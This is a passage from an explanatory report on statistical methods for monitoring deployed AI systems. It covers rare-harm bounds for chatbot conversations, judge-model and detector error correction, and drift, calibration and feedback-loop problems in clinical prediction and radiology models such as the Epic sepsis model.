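Named owners and thresholds don't help if the estimated harm rates are wrong, and it is easy to misjudge the rate of a rare harm. Suppose reviewers read 3,000 randomly chosen chatbot conversations and find no harmful ones. The true rate could still be above zero. If a share p of all conversations is harmful, the chance that n random conversations are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Zero events in n cases therefore gives a 95% upper bound of roughly 3/n, so 3,000 harmless conversations show only that the rate is probably below 0.1%. For a chatbot with 10 million conversations a day, that bound still allows up to 10,000 harmful ones daily.

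Reviewers would need 30,000 clean conversations to get the bound down to 0.01%. More serious harms may call for a higher confidence level than 95%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) bases the number of tests on how bad a wrong decision would be. It considers a regulator who thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and who regards releasing an unsafe model as 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. That regulator needs at least 915 clean tests if the harm rate at issue is 1%, 9,204 if it is 0.1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%. Current testing practice can comfortably manage 915 tests but not 92,097.

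The 3/n rule assumes that the sample is random and that the reviewer spots every harm. If the reviewer catches only a share s of them, the bound rises to 3/(sn). This matters a great deal when the reviewer is a judge model, a language model used to grade another system's outputs. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports that a judge model checking AI agents that handle customers' transactions caught about a fifth of the failures. At that rate, 3,000 clean verdicts would bound the harm at 0.5% instead of 0.1%. A company can know its judge's catch rate only if people have looked for failures independently, and without that work, a judge's report of zero problems sets no upper limit on the harm.

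### Why most flags are wrong when harm is rare

Most monitoring of chatbots relies on automatic detectors because there are too many conversations for people to read. A detector's sensitivity is the share of harmful cases it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless cases it does not flag.

Take 1,000,000 conversations, of which 0.1% are harmful, and a detector with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity.

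| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 flagged conversations are harmful, which gives a positive predictive value of 8.3%. The value is low because there are 999 harmless conversations for every harmful one, so wrongly flagging 1% of the harmless ones produces far more false flags than true ones.

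The positive predictive value depends on prevalence, the share of conversations in which the harm occurs. If the company had tested the same detector on a set in which half the conversations were harmful, 98.9% of its flags would have been correct. A vendor can truthfully report that figure even though eleven out of twelve flags will be false when the customer uses the detector.

The raw count is misleading too. The detector flags 1.089% of conversations, about eleven times the true rate of harm. But if the company knows the detector's error rates, it can work backward. The flagged share is made up of harmful conversations caught and harmless ones flagged by mistake:

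flagged share = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

Solving for prevalence gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published for medical screening in 1978, and which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out for judge models:

true prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that is (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1), or 0.00089 / 0.89, which is 0.1%, the right answer.

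The formula gives the right answer only if the company knows the specificity almost exactly. Suppose the company believes it is 99% but it is really 98.9%. The detector now flags 11,889 conversations, and the formula gives a prevalence of 0.21%. An error of a tenth of a percentage point has doubled the estimate, and the company may think it has a crisis. A mistake about sensitivity changes the estimate much less. If the detector really caught 80% of harmful conversations instead of 90%, the estimate would be 0.089%, only 11% too low.

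To measure a specificity of 99% to within a tenth of a percentage point, people would have to check about 38,000 harmless conversations, and few teams check anywhere near that many. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out that the formula can even give a negative prevalence if the flagged share falls below the assumed false positive rate. The formula also becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, which means the detector is barely better than guessing. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) identifies this as the point where the uncertainty can widen sharply.

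One solution is to narrow the search first. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) looked for harm to pregnant women and fetuses in police reports of car crashes, where such cases are very rare. It applied the correction only within a group of reports where apparent cases were about a thousand times as common as in the whole collection. Its estimate of specificity, 1.000 with an interval from 1.000 to 1.000, comes from 174 reports that people checked. That interval is surely too narrow, because even if all 174 reports were harmless and correctly classified, the result would be consistent with a false positive rate of 1.7%. An error of that size matters little in the narrowed group, but across the whole collection false positives would far outnumber real cases. The correction can't recover cases outside the group.

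### Which cases people should read

Human reviewers have limited time, so the plan needs a rule for choosing which cases they review. The simplest is a random sample, which gives every conversation the same chance of selection. A random sample is easy to analyze and can turn up harms that nobody thought to look for. But a random 10,000 of the million conversations would contain only about ten harmful ones, and finding ten would only narrow the total number of harmful conversations to between about 500 and 1,800.

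Risk-weighted sampling gives suspicious cases a higher chance of selection, then corrects for this when calculating the estimate. The team could use the same 10,000 reviews on 1,000 flagged conversations and 9,000 unflagged ones. Reviewers would find about 83 harmful conversations among the flagged ones. Each represents about 11 harmful flagged conversations, so the estimate is roughly 900 among all the flags, give or take 180. Because people judge the sampled flags directly, this estimate does not depend on the detector's specificity.

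The 9,000 unflagged conversations are worth reviewing because they are the only evidence about what the detector missed, even though reviewers should expect to find only about one harmful case among them. If reviewers find none, the 3/n rule still allows up to 330 missed cases among the 989,110 unflagged conversations. If they read only flagged conversations, they could not set any upper limit on missed cases.

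Pinterest, the image-sharing site, has used a more elaborate version every day for over a year. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which measures the share of views that go to content that breaks the site's rules. An item's chance of selection rises with its number of views and with a risk score from Pinterest's safety models, and every item has at least a small chance. A judge model labels the sample, and the calculation weights each item by the inverse of its chance of selection. For the same number of labels, this method found 6 to 11 times as many violations as sampling by views alone.

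Relying too heavily on the risk score to select cases, however, makes the estimate less precise. In the team's simulations, raising the score to the fourth power made the uncertainty nearly three times as wide as using the score unaltered. This is because a violation with a low score then has a tiny chance of selection, so it gets an enormous weight if it is selected. A risk score that had become less accurate also reduced precision, but it did not bias the estimate.

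Pinterest's judge has the specificity problem too. Dobi and colleagues calculate that at a prevalence of 0.1%, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half the detections false. They therefore tune the judge's instructions mainly to avoid false positives, and people check a random subset of each day's sample. The team normally publishes the uncorrected figure internally, but applies the correction once the false positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or when the judge's disagreement with human reviewers is large enough to look like a real trend.

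The sample size sets the alarm threshold. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, depending on the policy, Pinterest can typically detect a relative change of 5 to 6.5% from one week to the next. If the shift is bigger, Pinterest pages a named person on call. Before anyone accepts a rise as real, the judge labels the same items again and experts examine those that affected the estimate most. Pinterest keeps the actual rates secret, so outsiders can check only the method.

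Hospitals usually have less orderly data, which come from whichever clinicians choose to give feedback. Only about 5% of the people using ChatEHR's chat window rate its answers. Stanford's surgical tool received feedback at a higher rate, but the ratings were still not a random sample. The tool assessed 6,193 cases and flagged 1,582, or 26%. Doctors recorded a verdict on 1,077. Wang and colleagues used those verdicts to calculate a sensitivity of 94%, a specificity of 74% and a positive predictive value of 58%.

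The published figures imply that about 45% of the rated cases were flagged, compared with 26% of all cases. Doctors were evidently more likely to rate a patient whom the tool had flagged, which inflates the measured sensitivity. Weighting the ratings to match the full set of cases can correct for this. If 58% of all 1,582 flags were right, the tool found about 918 suitable patients. Doctors disagreed with about 3% of its negative verdicts, which implies about 138 missed patients among the 4,611 unflagged cases. Sensitivity would then be about 87%, so the tool would have missed roughly 13% of suitable patients instead of 6%. The estimate is rough because it assumes that the rated cases were typical of the flagged and unflagged groups.

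The doctors' decisions were also an unreliable standard for judging the tool. During development, Wang and colleagues had three people agree on the right answer for 232 past cases. Doctors' routine decisions had identified only 55% of the suitable patients. After launch, the researchers read the charts of all 19 patients whom the tool had apparently missed. They attributed only two of these misses to the language model, and in at least eight the doctor's "yes" was a mistake. They also read the charts of 15 patients whom the service never saw and whose flags a doctor had rejected as unnecessary. Six of those patients clearly met the criteria.

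Doctors could also see the tool's suggestion before they gave their own judgment, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. A hospital can avoid this by giving reviewers a random set of flagged and unflagged charts with the tool's answers hidden. This review takes staff time beyond the ordinary workflow, so the plan and the budget both need to list it separately.

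## Detecting decline in clinical prediction and imaging models

Drift can make a clinical model less accurate even if the software hasn't changed. Hospitals need ways to detect this decline, preferably before wrong predictions hurt anyone.

### Where drift comes from

The patients a model is used on can change. In April 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts because there were too many of them. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared alerts before and during the pandemic and named a shift in the mix of patients as a possible cause.

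Medical practice can change too. Suppose doctors order a certain blood test only when they suspect sepsis. A model trained on their records will treat the presence of the test as a warning sign. If the hospital later gives the test to everyone on admission, its presence indicates very little about sepsis, even though the patients haven't changed. *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* (2026) uses the term "concept drift" for a change in how inputs relate to outcomes, and gives new treatment guidelines as its example. In "dataset drift", the inputs themselves change, for instance because the laboratory bought new instruments.

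The third source is the data pipeline. Results arrive late, a field goes blank, or a new form records the same fact differently. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, calls this workflow-induced drift and treats the categories as overlapping. That seems right, since a pandemic, for example, changes patients, clinical practice and record-keeping at once.

*Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI* (2026) distinguishes sudden, gradual, cyclical and temporary drift. For example, a hospital that audits its model every July will miss a problem that returns each winter.

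A decline in model performance can have a modest but real effect on patients. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* (2022) tested a sepsis model trained on intensive care patients from 2008 to 2010 on patients from 2017 to 2019. With an alert threshold of 10% risk, for every 100 admissions, 11 of them with sepsis, the model missed one more septic patient and raised seven more false alarms than it had in 2008 to 2010.

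Finding the cause of the decline matters because different causes need different repairs. Refitting the risk scale (recalibration) may correct for a change in patients, but it would be a poor fix for a broken laboratory data feed.

### Calibration and the alert threshold

The AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk, so it would stay the same if a fault halved every predicted risk. But a patient with a 30% risk would appear to have a 15% risk, and might fall below the threshold for alerting a nurse.

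Calibration is the property that fault would damage. A model is well calibrated if predicted risks match observed frequencies, so that about 20 in 100 patients given a 20% risk have the outcome. Analysts usually check it on the logit scale, where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), by fitting a straight line:

logit(observed risk) = a + b·logit(predicted risk)

Perfect calibration gives an intercept a of 0 and a slope b of 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low. Changing the intercept moves the whole line up or down. At a predicted risk of 50% the logit is zero, so the intercept alone determines the observed risk there.

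Kopanitsa reports a = −0.36 and b = 0.71 for one hospital system after its first six months in use. A predicted risk of 80% has a logit of 1.386. Multiplying by 0.71 and subtracting 0.36 gives 0.624, which corresponds to an observed risk of 65%.

| Predicted risk | Observed risk |
|---|---|
| 5% | 8% |
| 10% | 13% |
| 22% | 22% |
| 50% | 41% |
| 80% | 65% |

The table applies if one regression estimated both a and b. Some analysts instead fix the slope at 1 and estimate only the intercept. An intercept of −0.36 would then mean that the predictions were too high on average, and the table would not apply. Kopanitsa doesn't specify which method the study used, so the table only illustrates the mathematics and is not a finding about that system.

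Now suppose a ward team reviews every patient whose displayed risk is at least 10%. With these values, a patient whose real risk is 10% has a displayed risk of only 7%. Patients whose displayed risk is between 7% and 10% therefore need a review but don't get one. The same drift causes false alarms for a team that acts at 50%, because patients whose displayed risk is between 50% and 62% trigger a call although their real risk is below 50%.

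Either error can occur without changing the number of alerts. If the scores stay the same but the outcomes of patients who receive them change, a dashboard that counts alerts will show nothing unusual.

### Four unchanged systems over two years

Kopanitsa followed four AI systems in routine use at one large healthcare organization for 18 to 24 months. System A predicts whether an inpatient will need intensive care within 24 hours, and System B predicts sepsis. System C supports diagnosis in specialist outpatient clinics. System D uses measurements from CT and MR scans to predict a bad outcome within 30 days. Each system made between 68,000 and 1,240,000 predictions. Nobody retrained the systems or changed their thresholds during the study.

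All four systems got worse. System A's AUROC fell from 0.82 in validation to 0.81 in the first six months and then to 0.78, while its calibration slope fell from 1.01 to 0.88 to 0.71. The last column of the table gives the label delay, the time between making a prediction and learning whether it was right.

| System | AUROC: validation, first 6 months, later | Slope: validation, first 6 months, later | Typical label delay |
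|---|---|---|---|
| A (intensive care) | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 | 1 to 3 days |
| B (sepsis) | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 | 3 to 14 days |
| C (diagnosis) | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 | 2 to 8 weeks |
| D (scan-based risk) | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 | 7 to 30 days |

Kopanitsa concludes that calibration tends to fail first, so a hospital that monitors only the AUROC will detect the decline late. The evidence for this is good in Systems A and B. In System A's first six months, the confidence interval for the calibration slope (0.82 to 0.94) was entirely below the one from validation (0.97 to 1.05), while the intervals for the AUROC still overlapped. System D fits this pattern less well, because its AUROC had already fallen by 0.03 in the first six months while the interval for its slope still included 1. Hospitals should therefore monitor both calibration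 and the AUROC.

Kopanitsa also looked for early warning signs by comparing the monthly slopes with signals that a hospital can see at once. Missing inputs tracked the decline much better than changes in patient demographics did. On a standardized scale, where a more negative number means a closer link with a falling slope, missing inputs scored −0.42 in System A, −0.38 in B, −0.24 in C and −0.21 in D. Demographic changes scored between −0.03 and −0.06, and none of these scores was distinguishable from zero. Delays in the data were also linked to the decline in every system except C. How often staff acknowledged or overrode alerts, which Kopanitsa could measure only for A and B, had no clear link with calibration in either.

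In Systems A and B, missing data increased most in recent vital signs, laboratory results still pending when the model ran, and forms that staff had not finished filling in. The models were increasingly making predictions before the relevant facts had been recorded. A hospital can count missing fields the same day, whereas System C's users may wait two months for a confirmed diagnosis. Even after the outcome is known, a correct warning can look wrong because treatment prevented the event it predicted.

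These results come from one institution and anonymized systems, so outsiders cannot identify the products or check what happened on the wards. The results are also only associations, and with 18 to 24 monthly points per system, two things that both worsen over time will tend to correlate whether or not one causes the other. Kopanitsa adjusted for time in the pooled analysis, however, and the link with missing inputs held in all 12 alternative versions of the model. Missing inputs and delays reportedly changed before or alongside performance, but the study does not report the lead time in weeks, which a hospital would need to know how much warning it was getting.

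The weak result for demographics also calls for caution, because the age and sex mix of one hospital's patients may change too little in two years to explain much. Kopanitsa warns against reading the result as proof that changes in the population are irrelevant. The study also excluded any system that staff had retrained or adjusted, so well-maintained models may do better than its results suggest.

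### The Epic Sepsis Model since 2021

An apparent decline can also come from a change in how the hospital counts, as with Stanford's surgical tool. This effect was large for the Epic Sepsis Model.

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) covered 38,455 hospitalizations and found the AUROC of 0.63 mentioned earlier, substantially worse than Epic had reported. According to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* (2026), only 12% of the alerts in that study were correct. Yet one of the researchers said in University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* (2021) that Epic's own analysis wasn't wrong. Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which the Michigan team considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful.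 The first version also used antibiotics as an input, so its score could partly reflect a suspicion the doctor already had.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* compared the two versions on 227,091 encounters in four US health systems. The second version had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first. But in August 2025 Epic counted more than 100 organizations still using the first version and 95 using the second.

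Hospitals still need to check the second version locally. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan would have had to set the alert at a score of 14 and Emory Healthcare at 37, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more cases or flag many more patients than it intended. Even with the threshold set for each site, only 13 to 26% of the patients flagged had sepsis. The study also excluded 10 to 30% of septic patients at each site because they met the criteria within the first hour without a blood count, and Epic advises against using scores from that period. The AUROC therefore doesn't include these patients, and a hospital has to find them some other way.

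Measured performance also depends on whether researchers evaluate whole hospital visits or individual scores. At Michigan, the AUROC was 0.82 when they judged each visit as a whole, but 0.75 when they judged each score by whether sepsis followed within four hours.

The definition of sepsis can affect measured performance even more. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version silently on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group, and scored the same predictions against three standard definitions. The AUROC was 0.94 with the definition used for US quality reporting, 0.89 with the one most common in research, and 0.85 with the one designed for public health surveillance. A hospital that switched from the first definition to the last would see the AUROC fall by 0.09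 without any change in the model, which is more than twice what System A lost over its whole time in use.

A hospital's AUROC can also change when the hospital changes which patients it includes. With the research definition, the AUROC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. More than two-thirds of all encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home. Few of those patients had sepsis, and many were presumably easy to rank as low risk. If a hospital starts treating more minor cases, its AUROC may rise even if the model does no better for patients who are hard to judge.

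Dutta and colleagues detected no drift over their study of about five and a half months. They tracked the AUROC and a related measure of precision each week, and System A's AUROC fell by only 0.01 in its first six months. This result is reassuring about how well the scores ranked patients, but it doesn't show whether calibration was slipping. They also point out that the Epic score is not a probability, so a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. To track calibration, a hospital has to convert scores into risks using data from its own past patients, then watch for changes from that baseline.

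### Control charts and cumulative sums

Once a hospital has settled its definitions, it has to decide when a change is too large to be due to chance. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* (2025) describes statistical process control, a method from manufacturing. A monitoring team uses past data to set limits around the normal range, then investigates any result outside them.

A simple control chart treats each month separately, so it catches sudden failures well but often misses slow ones. Suppose a hospital gets 100 alerts a month and 20% are normally correct. Chance alone moves that figure by about 4 percentage points, so limits set three times this amount above and below 20% would be 8% and 32%. If the true figure fell to 14%, the chart would raise an alarm in only about one month in 40.

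A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up the deviations instead. After six months with 14% of alerts correct, the hospital would have about 36 fewer correct alerts than expected out of 600. Chance variation over that many alerts is about 10, so the total shortfall is hard to attribute to chance.

The risk-adjusted version accounts for some patients being more likely than others to have a positive result. Say the team wants to detect an R-fold rise in the odds, and a patient's expected probability of a positive result is p. A positive result adds ln(R / (1 − p + Rp)) to the sum, and a negative one subtracts ln(1 − p + Rp). With R = 2 and p = 10%, a positive adds 0.60 and a negative subtracts 0.095. While one result in ten is positive, the subtractions slightly outweigh the additions, and teams usually stop the sum from going below zero. If the odds double, about 18% of results become positive and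 the sum starts to climb. Crossing a limit set in advance triggers an investigation.

This calculation can use either patients' outcomes or the software's outputs. If the hospital uses outputs, it can start at once, but it learns only that they have changed and must check separately whether they are wrong.

### Monitoring scans before the diagnosis is known

That trade-off is especially important in radiology. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) reports that radiology accounted for about 76% of the AI devices the US Food and Drug Administration had authorized by December 2025. Most of these radiology devices are closed products, so a hospital can see the image and the answer but not the model's internal computations.

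One way to monitor a model is to compare its outputs with those of other models. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, trained five models to detect bleeding in the brain, as a commercial product does, and counted how many agreed with the product on each scan. Disagreement is a signal for the radiologist to examine that scan more carefully.

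They tested this on 2,919 scans from Stanford. The product was wrong on 592, and at least one of the five models disagreed with it on 454 of those. On the other 138, all five agreed with the wrong answer. The totals in the paper add up only if 117 of these were missed bleeds. Many were very faint, which is why all six systems could miss them.

Unanimous agreement could therefore give false confidence, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge. In their test set, where 45% of the scans showed a bleed, 12% of the unanimous all-clears were wrong. If 6.5% of scans showed a bleed, as in Stanford's emergency units, the same error rates would make about 1.2% of the all-clears wrong. That is much lower, but still concerning because a bleed can kill a patient within hours.

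The ensemble was also much better at correcting false alarms than at finding missed bleeds. When 5% of scans showed a bleed, reviewing the doubtful positive results raised their accuracy by a relative 38%, with a false alarm rate of 0.14%. For scans the product had marked clear, the gain was 0.41% and the false alarm rate was 1.4%. Both gains assume that the radiologist is always right on a second look. Fang and colleagues suggest tracking agreement over time to detect drift, but they haven't tested this, and a new scanner might cause all six models to make the same errors.

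*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this British service on old chest X-rays at two National Health Service trusts, using two commercial AI products. "Federated" means that each hospital analyzes its own images and shares only summaries. The service doesn't try to judge individual answers. Several of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, the company behind the platform.

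FAMOS monitors three things, starting with whether an image looks unusual. At one trust it flagged 78 of 898 X-rays, and about 90% of those had real quality problems, such as bad positioning or a medical device in view. This is useful for catching poor images, but the researchers set the threshold to flag roughly the most unusual tenth of that same batch, so the system would have flagged about as many images whatever their overall quality. To detect drift, a hospital would have to keep the threshold from an earlier period and see whether more images crossed it.

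Second, FAMOS tracks how often the AI reports each finding, using risk-adjusted CUSUMs set to detect a doubling or halving of the odds. The researchers ran 5,000 simulations for each finding to set limits with a 5% chance of a false alarm. Most findings were stable, but four gave a signal, including a rise in reports of masses in the middle of the chest. Some of those four may be false alarms, because each of the many charts had its own 5% chance of one. The adjustment covered only age and sex, so a real change in the patients' illnesses would also set off the alarm. A product that had always missed a certain kind of tumor would not set it off, because its outputs would not change.

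The third is how often human readers accept the AI's answer. At one trust, this rate showed no trend over ten sessions. At the other, where trainee radiologists did the work alongside their normal duties, the fitted rate rose from about 71% to 83%. The trainees may have grown complacent or correctly learned that the AI was usually right. Luis and colleagues can't tell which, because they had no confirmed diagnoses to check against. The trend itself is also uncertain, since each trust had only four readers.

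They also lost part of their evidence because the platform kept raw monitoring data for only 30 days. By the time they extracted the second trust's data, the records for the first two measures were gone. Any hospital could make this mistake, and it would be worse in live use. For a tool like Kopanitsa's System C, where a diagnosis can take eight weeks, a platform with a 30-day limit would delete the inputs before anyone knew which predictions were wrong.

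The simplest method is to have radiologists reread some of the images. UK law currently requires a human operator to sign off each X-ray report. If the law changes and AI reports normal X-rays with no human involved, hospitals will lose their usual audit, which compares one reader's report with another's. For that situation, *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) suggests that radiologists report a random selection of the X-rays that the AI called normal.

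Unlike the ensemble and FAMOS, this method directly estimates how often the AI is wrong. But like any random sample, it is imprecise for rare errors. Suppose 40% of X-rays are abnormal, and the AI catches 99% of those and correctly clears half of the normal ones. About 1.3% of the X-rays it calls normal are actually abnormal, so a radiologist who reads 300 of them should find about four. If the AI catches only 98% of abnormal X-rays, the expected number rises to about eight. An alarm set at eight missed cases would sound by chance about one time in 20 even if the AI had not changed, and would catch the doubling only about half the time.

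A second reading also can't catch what the radiologist misses. A faint tumor may escape both readings, and only a later scan or a cancer diagnosis will reveal it. Radiologists may also disagree on what counts as a miss because, as Nash and colleagues note, "normal" has no standard definition for chest X-rays. Old scars might be normal for an elderly patient with chronic lung disease but abnormal for a 25-year-old. The hospital has to define "normal" before the readings start, or changes in the error rate may reflect only which radiologist was on duty.

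If a hospital can use only one of the three methods, random re-reading is the best choice, because a measured error rate is more useful than a signal that something may have changed. It can begin with a few hundred images and no new software. The automatic methods are most useful for deciding where to add extra readings, for example on images from a scanner whose outputs have started to shift. Re-reading also has a benefit unrelated to monitoring. Nash and colleagues worry that radiologists who see only abnormal X-rays will lose their sense of what a normal one looks like, and they suggest giving them a random share of the normal ones.

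## Judging a clinical model whose warnings change what happens

A warning about the future is harder to check than a reading of an X-ray, because people act on the warning and can change the outcome. If a sepsis alert prompts a doctor to give antibiotics and the patient stays well, the record shows a high score and no sepsis, just as it would after a false alarm.

Suppose a model monitors 1,000 patients for signs that they will deteriorate, and flags 100 of them. Under ordinary care, 40 of the flagged patients and 10 of the other 900 would deteriorate. Doctors respond to the alerts and prevent 20 of the 40 deteriorations.

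| | Ordinary care | Doctors act on alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Unflagged patients who deteriorate | 10 of 900 | 10 of 900 |
| All deteriorations | 50 | 30 |
| Precision (positive predictive value) | 40% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 67% |
| AUROC | 0.87 | 0.79 |

Twenty fewer patients deteriorate, but all three accuracy measures get worse. The AUROC, which for a yes-or-no alert is the average of sensitivity and specificity, falls slightly more than it did in any of the four systems Kopanitsa followed. If treatment had worked every time, precision and sensitivity would both be zero, and a hospital that relied on its dashboard would switch off an alert that was helping patients.

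The bias can be large. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) reports simulations in which alerts raised the share of patients receiving treatment by 16 percentage points. Observed sensitivity then had a relative error of about 40%, and observed precision about 65%, although the model had not changed.

The number of unflagged patients who deteriorate stays at 10 in the table, which makes it an easy check on the model. Ansari and colleagues show that the outcomes of unflagged patients remain a fair test as long as the model affects care only through its alerts. If the model had really broken and caught only 20 of the 50 patients, precision would also be 20%, but 30 unflagged patients would deteriorate instead of 10. The check is less reliable where staff can see the score, since a low score may reassure them. The number of missed cases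 would also rise if the patients were sicker overall.

### When accuracy holds up and patients do worse

Evaluators can also make the opposite mistake and approve a harmful model because its predictions are accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical cancer center that wants to give less palliative radiotherapy. The center builds a model of six-month survival and reserves treatment for patients with the best outlook, who have slow-growing tumors. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the center withholds it from the patients it would help most.

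In an invented example, 60% of patients with slow tumors and 40% of those with fast tumors survived six months when everyone got radiotherapy. Under the new policy, survival stays at 60% for slow tumors but drops to 20% for fast ones. With equal numbers in each group, the AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.71. The model now separates survivors from non-survivors better because its use contributed to some of the deaths it predicted.

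Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this can happen in a simple setting, where doctors used to treat everyone or no one and now treat according to a score based on one yes-or-no feature. In the same setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after release has changed nobody's outcome, so it was useless for deciding treatment. Real hospitals are more complicated, and an AUROC alone can't show whether a model helps or harms patients. But when a model is meant to change outcomes, a steady calibration curve is less reassuring than it seems.

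### What a model learns from patients it helped to treat

Retraining on recent data, the usual remedy for drift, can stop a model from warning about patients who still need treatment. In the example of 1,000 patients, the recent data show that people with the warning signs deteriorate 20% of the time, but the rate is that low because the alerts led doctors to treat them. A retrained model therefore gives them a 20% risk. If the hospital's alert threshold is 30%, the alerts stop, doctors go back to ordinary care, and the number who deteriorate rises back to 40 of the 100.

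Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, call this naive updating. The scores can also settle instead of swinging back and forth. The paper describes a patient whose risk is 50% untreated and 10% with full treatment. Repeated retraining might settle on a score of 30%, which prompts a milder treatment that leaves the patient's risk at 30%. The score would be accurate, but the patient would be getting less treatment than the untreated risk calls for.

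Errors can also grow when a model is retrained on outcomes that its own predictions affected. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, give the example of ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body. A hospital offers it only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model predicts a 9% chance for certain transplant patients, so they don't get ECMO and they die. After retraining on those deaths, the model predicts a 0% chance for the next such patient. Better ECMO technology might have improved these patients' chances, but the hospital's data would never show it because they don't get ECMO.

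A 2023 simulation by Akhil Vaid and colleagues estimated the damage from retraining, using 130,000 intensive care admissions at two US institutions. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that a model predicting death lost 9 to 39% of its specificity after one round of retraining. In a second scenario, the hospital was already using a model for kidney injury when it built one for death, and the new model lost 8 to 15% of its specificity. When both models ran at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1 to 28%.

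The second scenario is the most awkward for hospitals because the team building the new model may not know that an older one shaped its data. Vaid calls this a "model-eat-model world" in the University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* These scenarios are simulations, and the loss in a real hospital would depend on how often doctors follow the model and how well the treatment works.

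The problem has already come up outside simulations. Scotland's SPARRA score predicts emergency hospital admissions, and family doctors could already see and act on version 3 when researchers built version 4. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* identifies this as a practical difficulty in replacing the score. According to *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020), a score is safer to retrain if nobody uses it to guide treatment.

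### Running silently, then withholding some alerts

The cleanest time to measure a model is before anyone sees its output. In a silent run, the software scores real patients and stores the results while care goes on as usual. Mass General Brigham tested the second Epic sepsis model this way. The drawback is a delay of several months, during which staff don't see warnings that might have helped. A silent run also gives only a baseline, which starts to go out of date on the day the alert goes live.

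A hospital can get the same quality of evidence later by withholding the alert for a small random sample of patients and observing what happens to them. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues call these patients a holdout set and propose retraining the model only on them. Patients who were scored but went untreated are not a suitable substitute, because doctors had reasons for not treating them.

Withholding alerts leads to some preventable deteriorations. If the hospital in the example withholds 100 alerts, it can measure precision to within about 10 percentage points either way, but 40 of those patients deteriorate instead of 20. Withholding only 25 alerts would reduce the preventable deteriorations from 20 to five, but the margin of error would widen to about 19 points, too wide to tell a precision of 40% from one of 25%.

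Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues nevertheless argue that it is often unethical not to have a holdout set, because a holdout set harms a limited group, whereas an inaccurate score harms people across the whole population. Under their assumptions, the total harm with a well-chosen holdout set grows in proportion to N^(2/3), where N is the number of patients. With eight times as many patients, the total harm is four times as large, so the harm per patient is halved. If the score stays biased, the harm per patient doesn't shrink as the number of patients grows.

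Ansari and colleagues object that an alert can become part of standard care, and that withholding it then puts particular patients at risk or gives them less than a fair share of attention. The proof doesn't answer this objection, because it adds up harms over everybody and doesn't address what a hospital owes to the person in the holdout. The argument also has an internal tension, since each held-out patient loses more when the score is more useful.

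Withholding an alert from some patients seems easy to defend if nobody has shown that the alert helps, since those patients may lose nothing and may even avoid needless antibiotics. It is much harder to defend for something like TREWS, a sepsis alert associated with fewer deaths in hospital. A hospital using such an alert should at least first try every method that doesn't withhold alerts.

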